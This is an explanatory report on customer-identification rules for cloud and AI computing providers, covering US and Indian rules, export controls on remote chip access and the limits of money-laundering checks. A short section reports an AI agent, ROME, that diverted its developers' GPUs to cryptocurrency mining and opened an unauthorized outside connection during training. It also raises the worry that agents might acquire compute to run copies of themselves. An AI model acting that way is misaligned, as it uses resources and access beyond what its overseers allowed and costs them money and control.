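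An identity check at sign-up does not stop someone from hijacking the account later. The suspect in Mykolaiv allegedly broke into 1,500 accounts that belonged to other people, so such a check would have confirmed his victims' names. The log-in records that the proposal requires might help a provider notice when someone new uses an old account, but they cover only foreign customers. Once a provider had verified that an account's owners were all American, the rule would no longer apply to that account, even if a foreign thief later took it over.

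The department had no direct reply to this objection. Its best argument is more modest, that records of foreign customers would give the police somewhere to start. Even a customer who gives a false name uses a payment method and internet addresses that investigators can compare across accounts.

### A proposal without a final rule

The proposal is not in force, so US cloud companies have no duty to follow it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The entry is based on a copy of the text from March 2025. As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal.

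The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, including its instructions to require reports on AI training and identity checks by foreign resellers. Order 13984 remains in effect. A presidential notice of March 2026 extended the national emergency over cyberattacks for another year and listed the order among the steps taken under that emergency.

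The department could therefore still finish the central part of the rule, which covers special measures and identity checks by US providers. Whether it could also finish the part on foreign resellers is less clear, because Order 13984 also refers to people who sublease cloud services. The reports on AI training would need a new justification. The draft lists Order 13984 but not Order 14110 among its legal authorities, so the department might argue that the emergency powers behind both orders are enough. After nearly three years, it would be surprising if the department finished the rule without asking for comments again.

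In the meantime, the bureau has used export-control law to regulate one part of the field, remote access to advanced AI chips. That rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### India's directions

India's rule is broader. On April 28, 2022, its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions to data centers and to companies that sell cloud services, virtual private servers or virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address. CERT-In (2022) requires them to record each customer's validated address and contact numbers, ownership, reason for using the service, and the email and internet addresses used at registration. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Analyzing the new CERT-In Directions* explains that they must also record customers' validated names, the dates of hire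 and the internet addresses assigned to them, and keep all these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

Unlike the US proposal, India's directions cover domestic customers as well as foreign ones. They also require providers to ask customers why they want the service, as a bank might. But a stated purpose is useful only if someone compares it with what the customer does. Parks's invented training company, for example, helped him obtain more machines.

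The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan noted that the directions did not explain how to validate a customer's details or whether they applied to providers with no servers in India. The directions were due to take effect in late June 2022, but CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave small businesses more time to comply and all the listed providers more time to set up validation. The new deadline was September 25, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *CERT-In extends timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022).

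VPN companies objected most strongly, because many of them promise not to keep the records that India demanded. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) described the conflict soon after the announcement. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India that summer. ExpressVPN and Surfshark kept offering Indian internet addresses through servers in other countries, so their customers lost little and the Indian authorities gained no records. The large cloud companies stayed, and AWS opened a new group of data centers in Hyderabad in November 2022.

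A VPN company sells anonymity and can move its few rented servers in a week, while a cloud company has buildings in India and business customers who already give their names to receive invoices. India's experience therefore suggests that identity rules first drive out services built on anonymity. This somewhat supports the commenters who predicted that US customers would move abroad, but it offers little evidence of how ordinary cloud customers would react.

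When CERT-In issued the directions, disobeying them was punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300), or both. India's Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, argued that the directions went beyond CERT-In's legal powers. TechCrunch reported that Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores around the start of 2025 after government orders. There appears to be no published case of India punishing a cloud provider for failing to verify a customer.

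There appears to be no public study of whether the directions reduced abuse. Official counts of cyber incidents would be a poor guide because the directions also require companies to report incidents within six hours, and better reporting could raise the counts even if attacks fell. A more useful measure would be how often the police asked a provider for a customer's details and how often those details led to a real person.

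### Funnull as a test

Funnull may be the strongest example in favor of identity checks. The US Treasury sanctioned the Philippine company in May 2025 for supplying internet addresses to fake investment sites. In January 2025, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that the security company Silent Push had found Funnull using more than 1,200 addresses at Amazon and nearly 200 at Microsoft. Funnull, a content delivery network, directed visitors to its clients' scam sites through these addresses. Other companies are reluctant to block traffic from Amazon or Microsoft because so many legitimate websites use the same clouds.

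Silent Push called the practice "infrastructure laundering". It hides where a website really runs and who is behind it, but not where money came from. The operators of the scam sites would still have needed to launder what they stole.

Amazon told Krebs that it already knew about the activity and had been suspending the accounts, which it said Funnull had obtained by fraud and never paid for. So the providers were closing accounts while Funnull kept acquiring new ones, much as Parks had done on a smaller scale. The Treasury, however, described Funnull as buying addresses in bulk from cloud companies. Both descriptions could be true if Funnull paid some providers and cheated others, or if it bought through intermediaries.

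Under the US proposal, Funnull would have had to prove its identity and name its owners, as any foreign customer would. Because it passed cloud services on to others, it would also have counted as a foreign reseller and had to identify the scammers it supplied. An honest reseller could have met these requirements, but Funnull would have had to lie, and whether it got an account would have depended on how well each provider checked. A provider that checked only whether a name was genuine could have accepted one that Funnull had stolen.

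Special measures might have been less useful than they seem, because the proposal defines malicious activity as an attempt to compromise computer systems or the information on them. A fake investment site can deceive victims into sending money without breaking into anything. According to the Treasury, Funnull bought a repository of code that web developers used and altered the code so that visitors to legitimate websites landed on scam and gambling sites. That would fit the definition, but a company that only hosted scams might not.

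The Treasury was able to sanction Funnull and its administrator, a Chinese national named Liu Lizhi, without the proposal. But the sanctions are hard to apply if Funnull opens its next account under another name. The case is therefore good evidence that providers need a way to connect accounts to the people behind them, but weaker evidence that collecting names at sign-up would give them one.

### Identity without the money

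The US proposal uses terms from banking, such as "customer identification program", "beneficial owner" and "red flag". But neither the proposal nor India's directions would require cloud providers to examine their customers' payments for signs of crime.

| | US money services businesses | US cloud proposal | India's directions for cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Stop illicit money | Stop foreign cyberattacks | Help investigate cyber incidents |
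| Owners of corporate customers | No general duty to identify them | Identify them, and verify foreign ones | Record ownership |
| Monitoring of payments | Yes | No | No |
| Reports to the government | Suspicious transactions | Yearly certifications and large AI training runs | Cyber incidents, within six hours |
| Records | Five years | Two years after closure or last use | At least five years after the customer leaves |
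| Status in December 2026 | In force | Proposed | In force |

India's directions require cloud companies to keep customer details but not financial transaction records. Cryptocurrency exchanges and wallet companies must keep both for five years (Internet Society, 2022).

The Commerce Department came closest to proposing bank-like duties for cloud providers when it asked whether they should report red flags to the government. These reports would resemble suspicious activity reports but would concern hacking. A customer who paid promptly in stolen cryptocurrency and didn't attack anyone would probably not raise a red flag.

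The proposal would still have preserved some evidence of laundering. A provider would have recorded the wallet from which a foreign customer paid, and an investigator who later linked that wallet to a theft could have asked for the customer's file. The provider would not have had to check the wallet, even though it may be the first business able to check coins sent straight from a private wallet. With a card payment or bank transfer, a financial firm has usually had a chance to screen the money already.

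## Customer checks for AI computing: the frontier proposals and the 2026 US remote-access rule

India's directions and the 2024 US proposal cover customers of every size, down to someone renting a single server. AI researchers have proposed checks that would cover only a few very large customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that US cloud companies identify anyone who rents enough computing to develop a "frontier" model, a highly capable AI model that could help people carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons. Without these checks, the government might not learn of such a model until it was finished.

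### A threshold for the largest customers

Egan and Heim took the idea from banking. A provider would verify the identity of each customer above the threshold, keep records, look for signs of fraud, and tell the Commerce Department about any customer who matched a government high-risk profile. The government could then require the provider to refuse service.

The threshold would be a number of calculations, which providers can work out fairly easily from the chip-hours they already bill for. The government would have to revise it regularly because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing.

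Some members of Congress wanted to ban Chinese customers from renting advanced chips. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because rented computing is easier to control than exported chips. Nobody can recall a chip from China, but a provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut off a rental at any time. A ban would also cost American companies sales and push Chinese companies toward suppliers elsewhere.

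The scheme's procedures resemble bank rules, but it would cover fewer customers. A money services business has to report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, partly because launderers can divide a large sum into small ones. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to exempt developers who are not working at the frontier. A high threshold makes sense if the danger comes from one enormous training run, but it would miss almost everyone who steals computing or pays for it with stolen money.

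### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers in AI regulation: security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. A cloud provider would protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify who the customers were and roughly what they were doing, and restrict service for customers who broke the rules. The paper notes that airlines already do similar work for governments when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some passengers board.

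Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data would probably be enough for a provider to estimate how much computing a job used, and to tell whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's files. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data went into a model or whether the customer had tested it for dangerous abilities.

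The same kind of record might reveal mining, because a miner repeats one calculation at full power for days. That pattern should be at least as easy to recognize as a training run. But a provider would have to look at small accounts to find most miners, and this scheme would concentrate on large ones.

It would also miss most resale of stolen AI access, because buyers of stolen API keys want to use ready-made models. Egan and Heim's proposal did not cover running finished models. Heim and colleagues excluded companies that sell access to a ready-made model rather than to machines on which the customer can run anything.

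### What $3.5 million buys

A threshold is only useful if providers can measure computing in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula for a customer's total:

computing used = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The operations are calculations on numbers with a decimal point, which make up most of the work of training an AI model. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. A provider that cannot measure utilization can assume a typical value, or estimate the amount of computing from the electricity used.

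Parks took about $3.5 million of computing in 2021. The same amount spent renting Nvidia H100s today would buy about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for training an AI model. At $2.50 an hour, it would cover 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 5 billion chip-seconds, and an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40 percent utilization. At Akash's more recent average price of $2.73 an hour, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

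The table compares this with thresholds that governments have used for AI models, at the same price and utilization.

| Threshold or example | Operations | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for calling a model general-purpose | 10²³ | $190,000 |
| Parks's $3.5 million, spent on H100s | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | $3.5 million |
| EU presumption that a model poses systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $19 million |
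| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 10²⁶ | $190 million |

Biden's revoked Order 14110 also used 10²⁶ as its general threshold, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

Parks's budget would therefore buy less than a fifth of the computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than 2 percent of California's threshold. The $5.2 million that Ho charged to someone else's card would buy 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also well below both thresholds. Even if renters had spent all of Akash's 2025 revenue on H100s for a single model, they would have bought only about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

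Parks's budget exceeds 10²³ operations. A government could set the threshold for customer checks there, but the checks would then also cover any business that spent $190,000 on H100s, including many with no interest in building a frontier model.

The formula can also miss customers who are mining. Hash functions use whole-number operations, so a provider that measured utilization precisely might record almost no computing for a miner running the chips at full power. An estimate based on billed hours would include the miner. The specialized machines that hash rental companies use for Bitcoin cannot train an AI model, so a customer like APT43 could rent any number of them without approaching an AI threshold.

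### The November 2026 rule

Rented computing used to fall outside US export controls. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that policy, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s without a license could still rent them from a data center in another country. FinCEN also decided in 2014 that computer rental was outside its own regulations.

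The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, closes much of that gap. A company now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies a large volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order, so searching its text for "artificial intelligence" finds very little.

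The bureau will consider license applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

The license requirement applies to the chips, and only indirectly to their rental. In July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, Congress was still considering a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access directly. By regulating the chip supply, the bureau could act without waiting for Congress. This approach mainly reaches data centers abroad, whereas the 2024 customer-identification proposal covered US providers but not their foreign subsidiaries.

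According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it. FinCEN is part of the Treasury, but the license requirement has little to do with money laundering. It depends on where the customer's parent company is based and how much computing the data center supplies. A company based in Singapore that paid for a small rental with stolen coins would not trigger it.

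The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*).

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

The rule covers data centers that supply such companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 333 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

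TPP measures the capacity available at a given moment, whereas AI laws usually count the total computing that went into a model. A customer who trained a model on 760 H100s for a year at 40 percent utilization would use almost 10²⁵ operations in total, close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At Akash's average price, the rental would cost about $18 million.

Parks's $3.5 million would pay for about 220 H100s running continuously for the eight months of his scheme. Even if every customer involved were Chinese, that would be less than 30 percent of the threshold.

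The rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", which are facilities on a network that share resources, balance work and copy data as if they were one, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing its machines between them. Suppose a company provides Chinese customers with 500 H100s at each of two sites. Each site's 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their combined 15.8 million is above it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider keeping the computing they provide to such customers separate from the rest. It also identifies the method of adding up computing as an important subject for public comments, due by January 19, 2027.

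The requirement also applies when a data center changes its business. If an operator bought chips for local customers and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it would need a license at that point. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says the rule contains contestable claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal.

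### Why suppliers have to ask

US export law defines knowledge broadly, so a requirement that applies only when a supplier "knows" something does not reward suppliers who ask no questions. Knowledge includes having "reason to know", as JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* explains in connection with another export rule. Warning signs create a duty to inquire, and a company may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from saying what they want the chips for.

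The November rule explicitly requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on each customer and find out whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls it, even through other companies. A supplier that collected only a company name would be taking a considerable risk.

Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) warns that companies can no longer rely solely on customer certifications when circumstances suggest that somebody may be diverting chips. It recommends looking at the data center's business model, how it divides its computing among customers, who is financing the project and which intermediaries are involved. A supplier reviewing the financing could notice suspicious money, but the review is meant to find a hidden Chinese owner.

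For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters collect a customer's ownership structure, the names of its executives and major shareholders, its intended use of the chips, and its facility addresses. Software could compare these with company registers and lists of restricted parties. They rate the method as only moderately effective, because the registers may be incomplete or out of date and a sophisticated buyer can hide behind several companies. It also works best before the sale and can't monitor what the customer does later.

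Even a physical inspection can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men associated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a site with dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to distant servers. That could help catch smugglers, but it would not help identify remote customers, because the chips they use stay where they are allowed to be.

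### Chips sold to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security had already required customer checks in a narrower case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allows case-by-case review of applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse these applications.

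One condition is that the buyer has "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must describe those procedures to the bureau and list any intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, one of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not give prohibited users remote access to models trained on those chips.

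The rule does not list the documents a buyer must collect from its customers, so the checks could vary considerably between buyers. Oddly, a Chinese cloud company that buys H200s under this policy must satisfy the US government that it screens its customers, while an American cloud company has no general duty to identify its domestic customers.

These conditions are also meant to keep chips from particular users, such as armed forces and weapons programs. They would not bar a fraudster with no connection to either, however the fraudster paid.

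### Microsoft's proposal

On December 8, 2026, Microsoft asked Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027. Its plan has five parts (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft asks Congress for power to halt dangerous AI model releases*): legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, government testing of frontier models before release, customer checks by cloud providers, better responses to incidents, and closer international cooperation.

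Accounts of the customer checks differ on their scope. Constantin writes that cloud providers would have to know which customers access AI models. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, writes that the checks would apply to providers selling "frontier-scale compute". Constantin's version could cover a person using a model through a small account, so it might matter for stolen AI access. Mills's version is much closer to Egan and Heim's proposal and would leave most of the documented fraud below the threshold.

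Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was already calling for customer checks in 2023, and Egan and Heim cited him in support of their own proposal. Smith now says that "AI is slipping beyond our control" and has joined other technology executives in asking for legal limits.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest. It rents out computing and can spread the cost of a compliance department over millions of customers, which a small competitor can't do. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and thinks the campaign looks like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals.

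Whether that criticism applies to customer checks depends on the threshold. A check that applied only to frontier-scale rentals would spare most small providers, since few of them have enough chips to offer one. It would burden mid-sized providers more, since they might have several thousand GPUs but few lawyers. Smith has also suggested limits that would hurt Microsoft. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the most powerful computing might belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company like his.

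Better customer identification would not have prevented Microsoft's own problem with Storm-2139, because the stolen keys belonged to genuine customers who would have passed any check.

### Splitting the work

A customer who wants to stay below a threshold can rent from several providers at once. If ten providers each supplied 10²⁴ of the 10²⁵ operations a customer needed, none would have a reason to report the customer. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information about their customers, much as US banks may share information about suspected money laundering.

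Splitting a training run between providers is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange data, and connections between companies' data centers are slower than those inside one. Mining is easy to split because each guess is independent of the others. A miner with 1,000 machines at each of ten providers does as well as one with 10,000 at a single provider. A high threshold is therefore easiest for miners to avoid.

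Sharing information would help with both problems but create others. The largest cloud providers also build AI models or have invested in companies that do. A start-up might not want them to tell each other how much computing it was renting, since that could reveal when it was about to train a new model. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers could share without breaking competition law.

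Heim and colleagues describe balancing privacy against reducing risk as a critical challenge. They propose relying as far as possible on information that providers already collect for billing. This limit is reasonable for a scheme that covers a few dozen very large customers. It would be harder to defend if a government lowered the threshold far enough to catch people like Parks, because providers would then send that government records about many thousands of ordinary businesses.

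### Training without a data center

Decentralized training avoids the usual provider. Many owners contribute machines over the internet, and software combines their work into one model. The main obstacle is slow connections. Researchers have reduced this problem by having the machines exchange updates less often and compress what they send.

Decentralized training is still modest in scale. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that it trained on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives an estimate of 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the same rule. Anyone with suitable hardware could join that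 run without approval.

Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, but a run would need about 21 times as much as Covenant-72B to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier runs. It also found that this amount had been growing about 20-fold a year, much faster than in frontier training. At that pace, decentralized runs could reach the EU's threshold by about 2027, although slow connections and the difficulty of recruiting enough machines may well prevent it.

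Both the frontier proposals and the November rule would be hard to apply to these networks. No single provider sees the whole job, so none can count the total computing used or identify everyone involved. One graphics card in someone's home is hardly a data center, although the scattered machines could arguably count as "linked data centers" because they share work over a network. A shop that sold the card would have no reason to know how the buyer planned to use it.

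Decentralized compute markets can already be used to move illicit value, and decentralized training adds little to that risk. A network that pays contributors in tokens can attract people with fake or hijacked machines, as io.net and Meson Network did. A large training run draws more attention from AI regulators, but they can't tell from the model's size where the machines or the money came from.

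### Software that rents its own machines

Customer checks assume that a person or company opens the account. An AI agent, software that can carry out a long series of actions by itself, could also rent a server if someone gave it a payment card or a cryptocurrency wallet. Many companies already let agents start and stop servers on their accounts, but the company remains the customer. Egan and Heim worried that an agent might seek out computing without permission, for example to run copies of itself. They proposed that providers confirm that whoever rents the computing is a legitimate legal entity.

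There is one reported case of an agent misusing computing to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behavior. Security alerts led them to find that the agent had diverted some of their GPUs to mining without being told to. It had also opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. The researchers thought the behavior was a side effect of the training. The amount the agent mined, if any, does not appear to be public.

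This was theft of computing in the sense that the machines did work their owner had not authorized, and the developer bore the cost. An identity check would not have helped because the agent was already running on the developer's own account. The developer discovered the mining because its security system monitored the machines' behavior.

An agent that had to pay for its own computing would lose money by mining. If it started with $10,000 and mined at Parks's cost ratio of 3.5, it would get back about $2,860. Spending that on more mining would return about $820, and a third round would leave about $230. To keep running, the agent would have to find paid work, get money some other way, or use machines that somebody else paid for. The last would essentially be cryptojacking, with software choosing the target.

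A decentralized market like Akash would be the easiest place for such an agent to rent openly, because a program can sign a payment from a wallet as easily as a person can. A large cloud company usually asks for a card and an email address, which the agent might get from its operator or steal.

Providers could require every account to name a person or company legally responsible for it. Investigators would then know whom to question if an operator had deliberately let an agent rent machines, but if the agent had taken over an existing customer's account, the person or company named would be the victim.

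## What customer checks would have caught, case by case

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and their record is the best available guide to what similar checks might achieve at computing providers.

### How much criminal money the checks intercept

Researchers often judge the checks by the interception rate, the share of estimated criminal proceeds that authorities seize or freeze. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), put the worldwide rate at less than 1 percent. OCCRP gives the study's figure as about 0.2 percent. *Ron Pol details his research* reports rates between 0.1 and 3.3 percent, which Pol calculated from countries' own data.

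Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) is harsher. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he estimates that authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or over $100 for each dollar recovered. He concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings cannot be definitive.

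Official European figures are somewhat higher. Between 2010 and 2014, EU countries froze about 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscated 1.1 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. The confiscation rate was still below 2 percent in January 2026, as Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports.

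All these rates depend on how much criminals earn, which nobody knows. Another EU report, quoted by Agence Europe, put the yearly profits of nine criminal markets at between €92 billion and €188 billion. The same seizures, about €4.1 billion, were between 2.2 and 4.4 percent of those profits. The amount seized is also an imperfect measure of how well the checks work, because police find some of the money without help from a bank.

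The interception rate also leaves out deterrence. The Moneyness blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the checks work partly by forcing criminals into costly detours. APT43 may be an example. It seems to have turned to cloud mining partly because the police were watching mixers, which would probably have been cheaper.

If many criminals were taking such detours, laundering should be getting more expensive. But Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. This doesn't prove that the checks deter nobody, because researchers can't observe what would have happened without them. Countries that comply well tend to have less crime, but Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out that they also tend to be richer,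 so comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either.

### What investigators get from the reports

Suspicious activity reports have a better record of helping investigators. US firms filed 4.8 million of them in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About a tenth of the investigations the IRS's criminal division opened that year began with one. In the FBI's program on complex financial crime, 38.8 percent of active investigations were linked to a suspicious activity report or a large cash transaction report, although a link does not show that the report helped.

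Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 even when nothing about them seems suspicious. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million such reports between 2014 and 2023. Law enforcement looked at about 5.4 percent of them, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). A rule that made cloud companies report every large rental would probably also produce many reports that law enforcement doesn't look at.

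More reports do not reliably lead to more convictions. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared reports filed in 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions over the following years. It found no relationship after allowing for differences between countries and a common trend over time, although the two had seemed to rise together. One possible explanation is that banks report too much to avoid fines, which makes the useful reports harder to find. However, the study counted only laundering convictions, so a report that helped to convict someone like Parks, who pleaded guilty to fraud, would not have counted as a success.

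Speed seems to matter more than volume. FinCEN runs a program that asks foreign authorities to freeze stolen money soon after a fraud. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it, and its partners froze half. That share can't be compared directly with an interception rate below 1 percent, because the program only handles thefts that someone noticed and reported. But cloud account hijackings are often noticed and reported, because the victim receives a bill.

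### Costs and innocent customers

The cost of these checks is as uncertain as their benefit. Mayer Brown's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* (2025) cites a survey that put the cost above $60 billion a year, a fifth of Pol's figure, though the two may not cover the same countries. The US Treasury plans a pilot survey of what money services businesses spend on compliance (Orrick, 2026). It would be sensible to wait for the results before giving cloud companies the same duties.

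Customer checks can also harm innocent customers. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes a retiree whose bank closed her account after somebody deposited a suspicious $10,000 check in it. She was a victim of identity theft, but no other bank in Maryland would accept her, and it took her 16 months to clear her name. A company whose cloud account had been hijacked could face similar trouble if its provider treated it as the offender, and it might also lose its website and data.

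Identity checks also create files worth stealing. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support contractors to copy customers' data, including images of identity documents. The breach affected nearly 70,000 people. Someone like Ho could use such documents to pass another company's identity check.

### Four measures applied to the cases

The table assumes that the seller of the computing carries out each measure competently. Its entries are judgments about what would probably have happened, and several cases rest on allegations that no court has tested.

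| Case | Identity check at sign-up | Beneficial ownership | Monitoring of use and billing | Reporting to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | Partly: could link his later accounts to the first | Partly: he ran both companies | Yes: unpaid bills and thousands of GPUs | Partly: could link the two providers' losses |
| Ho | Weak: Merrill was a real person | No: he posed as an individual | Yes, if the provider had contacted Merrill | Partly: an earlier investigation |
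| PurpleUrchin | Yes: would make each account too expensive | No | Yes: many accounts ran the same software | Weak: each account was tiny |
| Hijacked cloud accounts | No: the customer was genuine | No | Yes: sudden heavy use | Yes: led to the Mykolaiv arrest |
| University supercomputers | Weak: only at the hosts that rented servers to the attackers | No | Yes: mining took up much of a machine | Partly |
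| Stolen AI access | No: the key belonged to a genuine customer | No | Yes: sudden heavy use | Partly: could link victims to one seller |
| APT43 | Weak: it used stolen identities | Weak: it could pose as an individual | Only by checking where the coins came from | Yes, if the seller kept records |
| Prince Group | No: it allegedly controlled the mines | Only at its banks and exchanges | Only at its banks and exchanges | Only by its banks and exchanges |
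| Fake GPUs on io.net | Partly: would make fakes more expensive | No | Yes: fakes failed test workloads | Weak |
| Funnull | Weak: it could use false names | Partly: if it named its real owners | Yes: repeated scam sites | Yes: could link several providers |
| Diverted mining work | Partly: at the pools that paid the attacker | No | Partly: a sudden jump in submitted work | Partly |

Checking Parks's identity would not have stopped him from opening his first account, because he could have given his real name, but it might have stopped him from opening a second. If his five accounts at one provider were of similar size, the provider could have avoided about four-fifths of its loss by refusing him after the first. Ownership checks could have connected his two companies, but MSB rules don't generally require them, and the 2024 US proposal would have exempted Parks because he was from Nebraska.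 Billing limits would have limited the loss even on the first account, whatever name he used.

Identity checks fail almost completely against hijackers, but reporting can help catch them. In the Mykolaiv case, the provider had no anti-money-laundering duty to report but went to Europol anyway, and its evidence led to an arrest.

The APT43 case is the strongest argument for keeping records, because a rental company's files could have shown where the value went even if the customer's name was false. But someone would first have had to trace stolen coins to the company. Even an MSB would not have had to report suspicious payments below $2,000, and a group that needed only enough money for a few servers might have stayed below that amount.

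The same threshold would exclude every PurpleUrchin account, unless the provider realized that the accounts were linked. If it reported all 130,000 separately, it would add almost 3 percent to the number of suspicious activity reports US firms file in a year, but reveal little about who was responsible.

A decentralized market can still include a company that is able to check renters. Jiang (2026), in *Crypto Money Laundering*, argues that decentralization is a matter of degree and that few projects are decentralized in every respect. On Akash, the escrow software can't examine a passport, but the company that takes card payments could ask renters for one.

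Jiang proposes a digital identity system in which people can make small transactions anonymously but must verify their identity for larger ones. A threshold of $2,000 a month on Akash would exempt someone renting a single H100 for 30 days, and probably most other renters. But a renter could avoid verification by splitting a large job among many wallets, unless the system could tell that one person owned them all.

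### Cheaper ways to stop the theft

In most of the theft cases, customers or intruders used far more computing than they should have been able to, which a spending cap would limit. If providers had allowed each new account only $5,000 of unpaid use, Parks would have needed 700 accounts to take $3.5 million. A cap of $1,000 a day would have cut losses by about 99 percent for the victims whose stolen AI access was used to run up $100,000 in charges in a day.

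Caps can also shut down an honest customer's service on its busiest day, which is why many providers avoid them. A provider could let customers choose their own cap and require a second person to approve any increase, so that an intruder who controls the account can't raise it alone. Some of the victims in Google's cases had never switched on the AI service they were charged for, so leaving a service off is not enough to prevent such charges.

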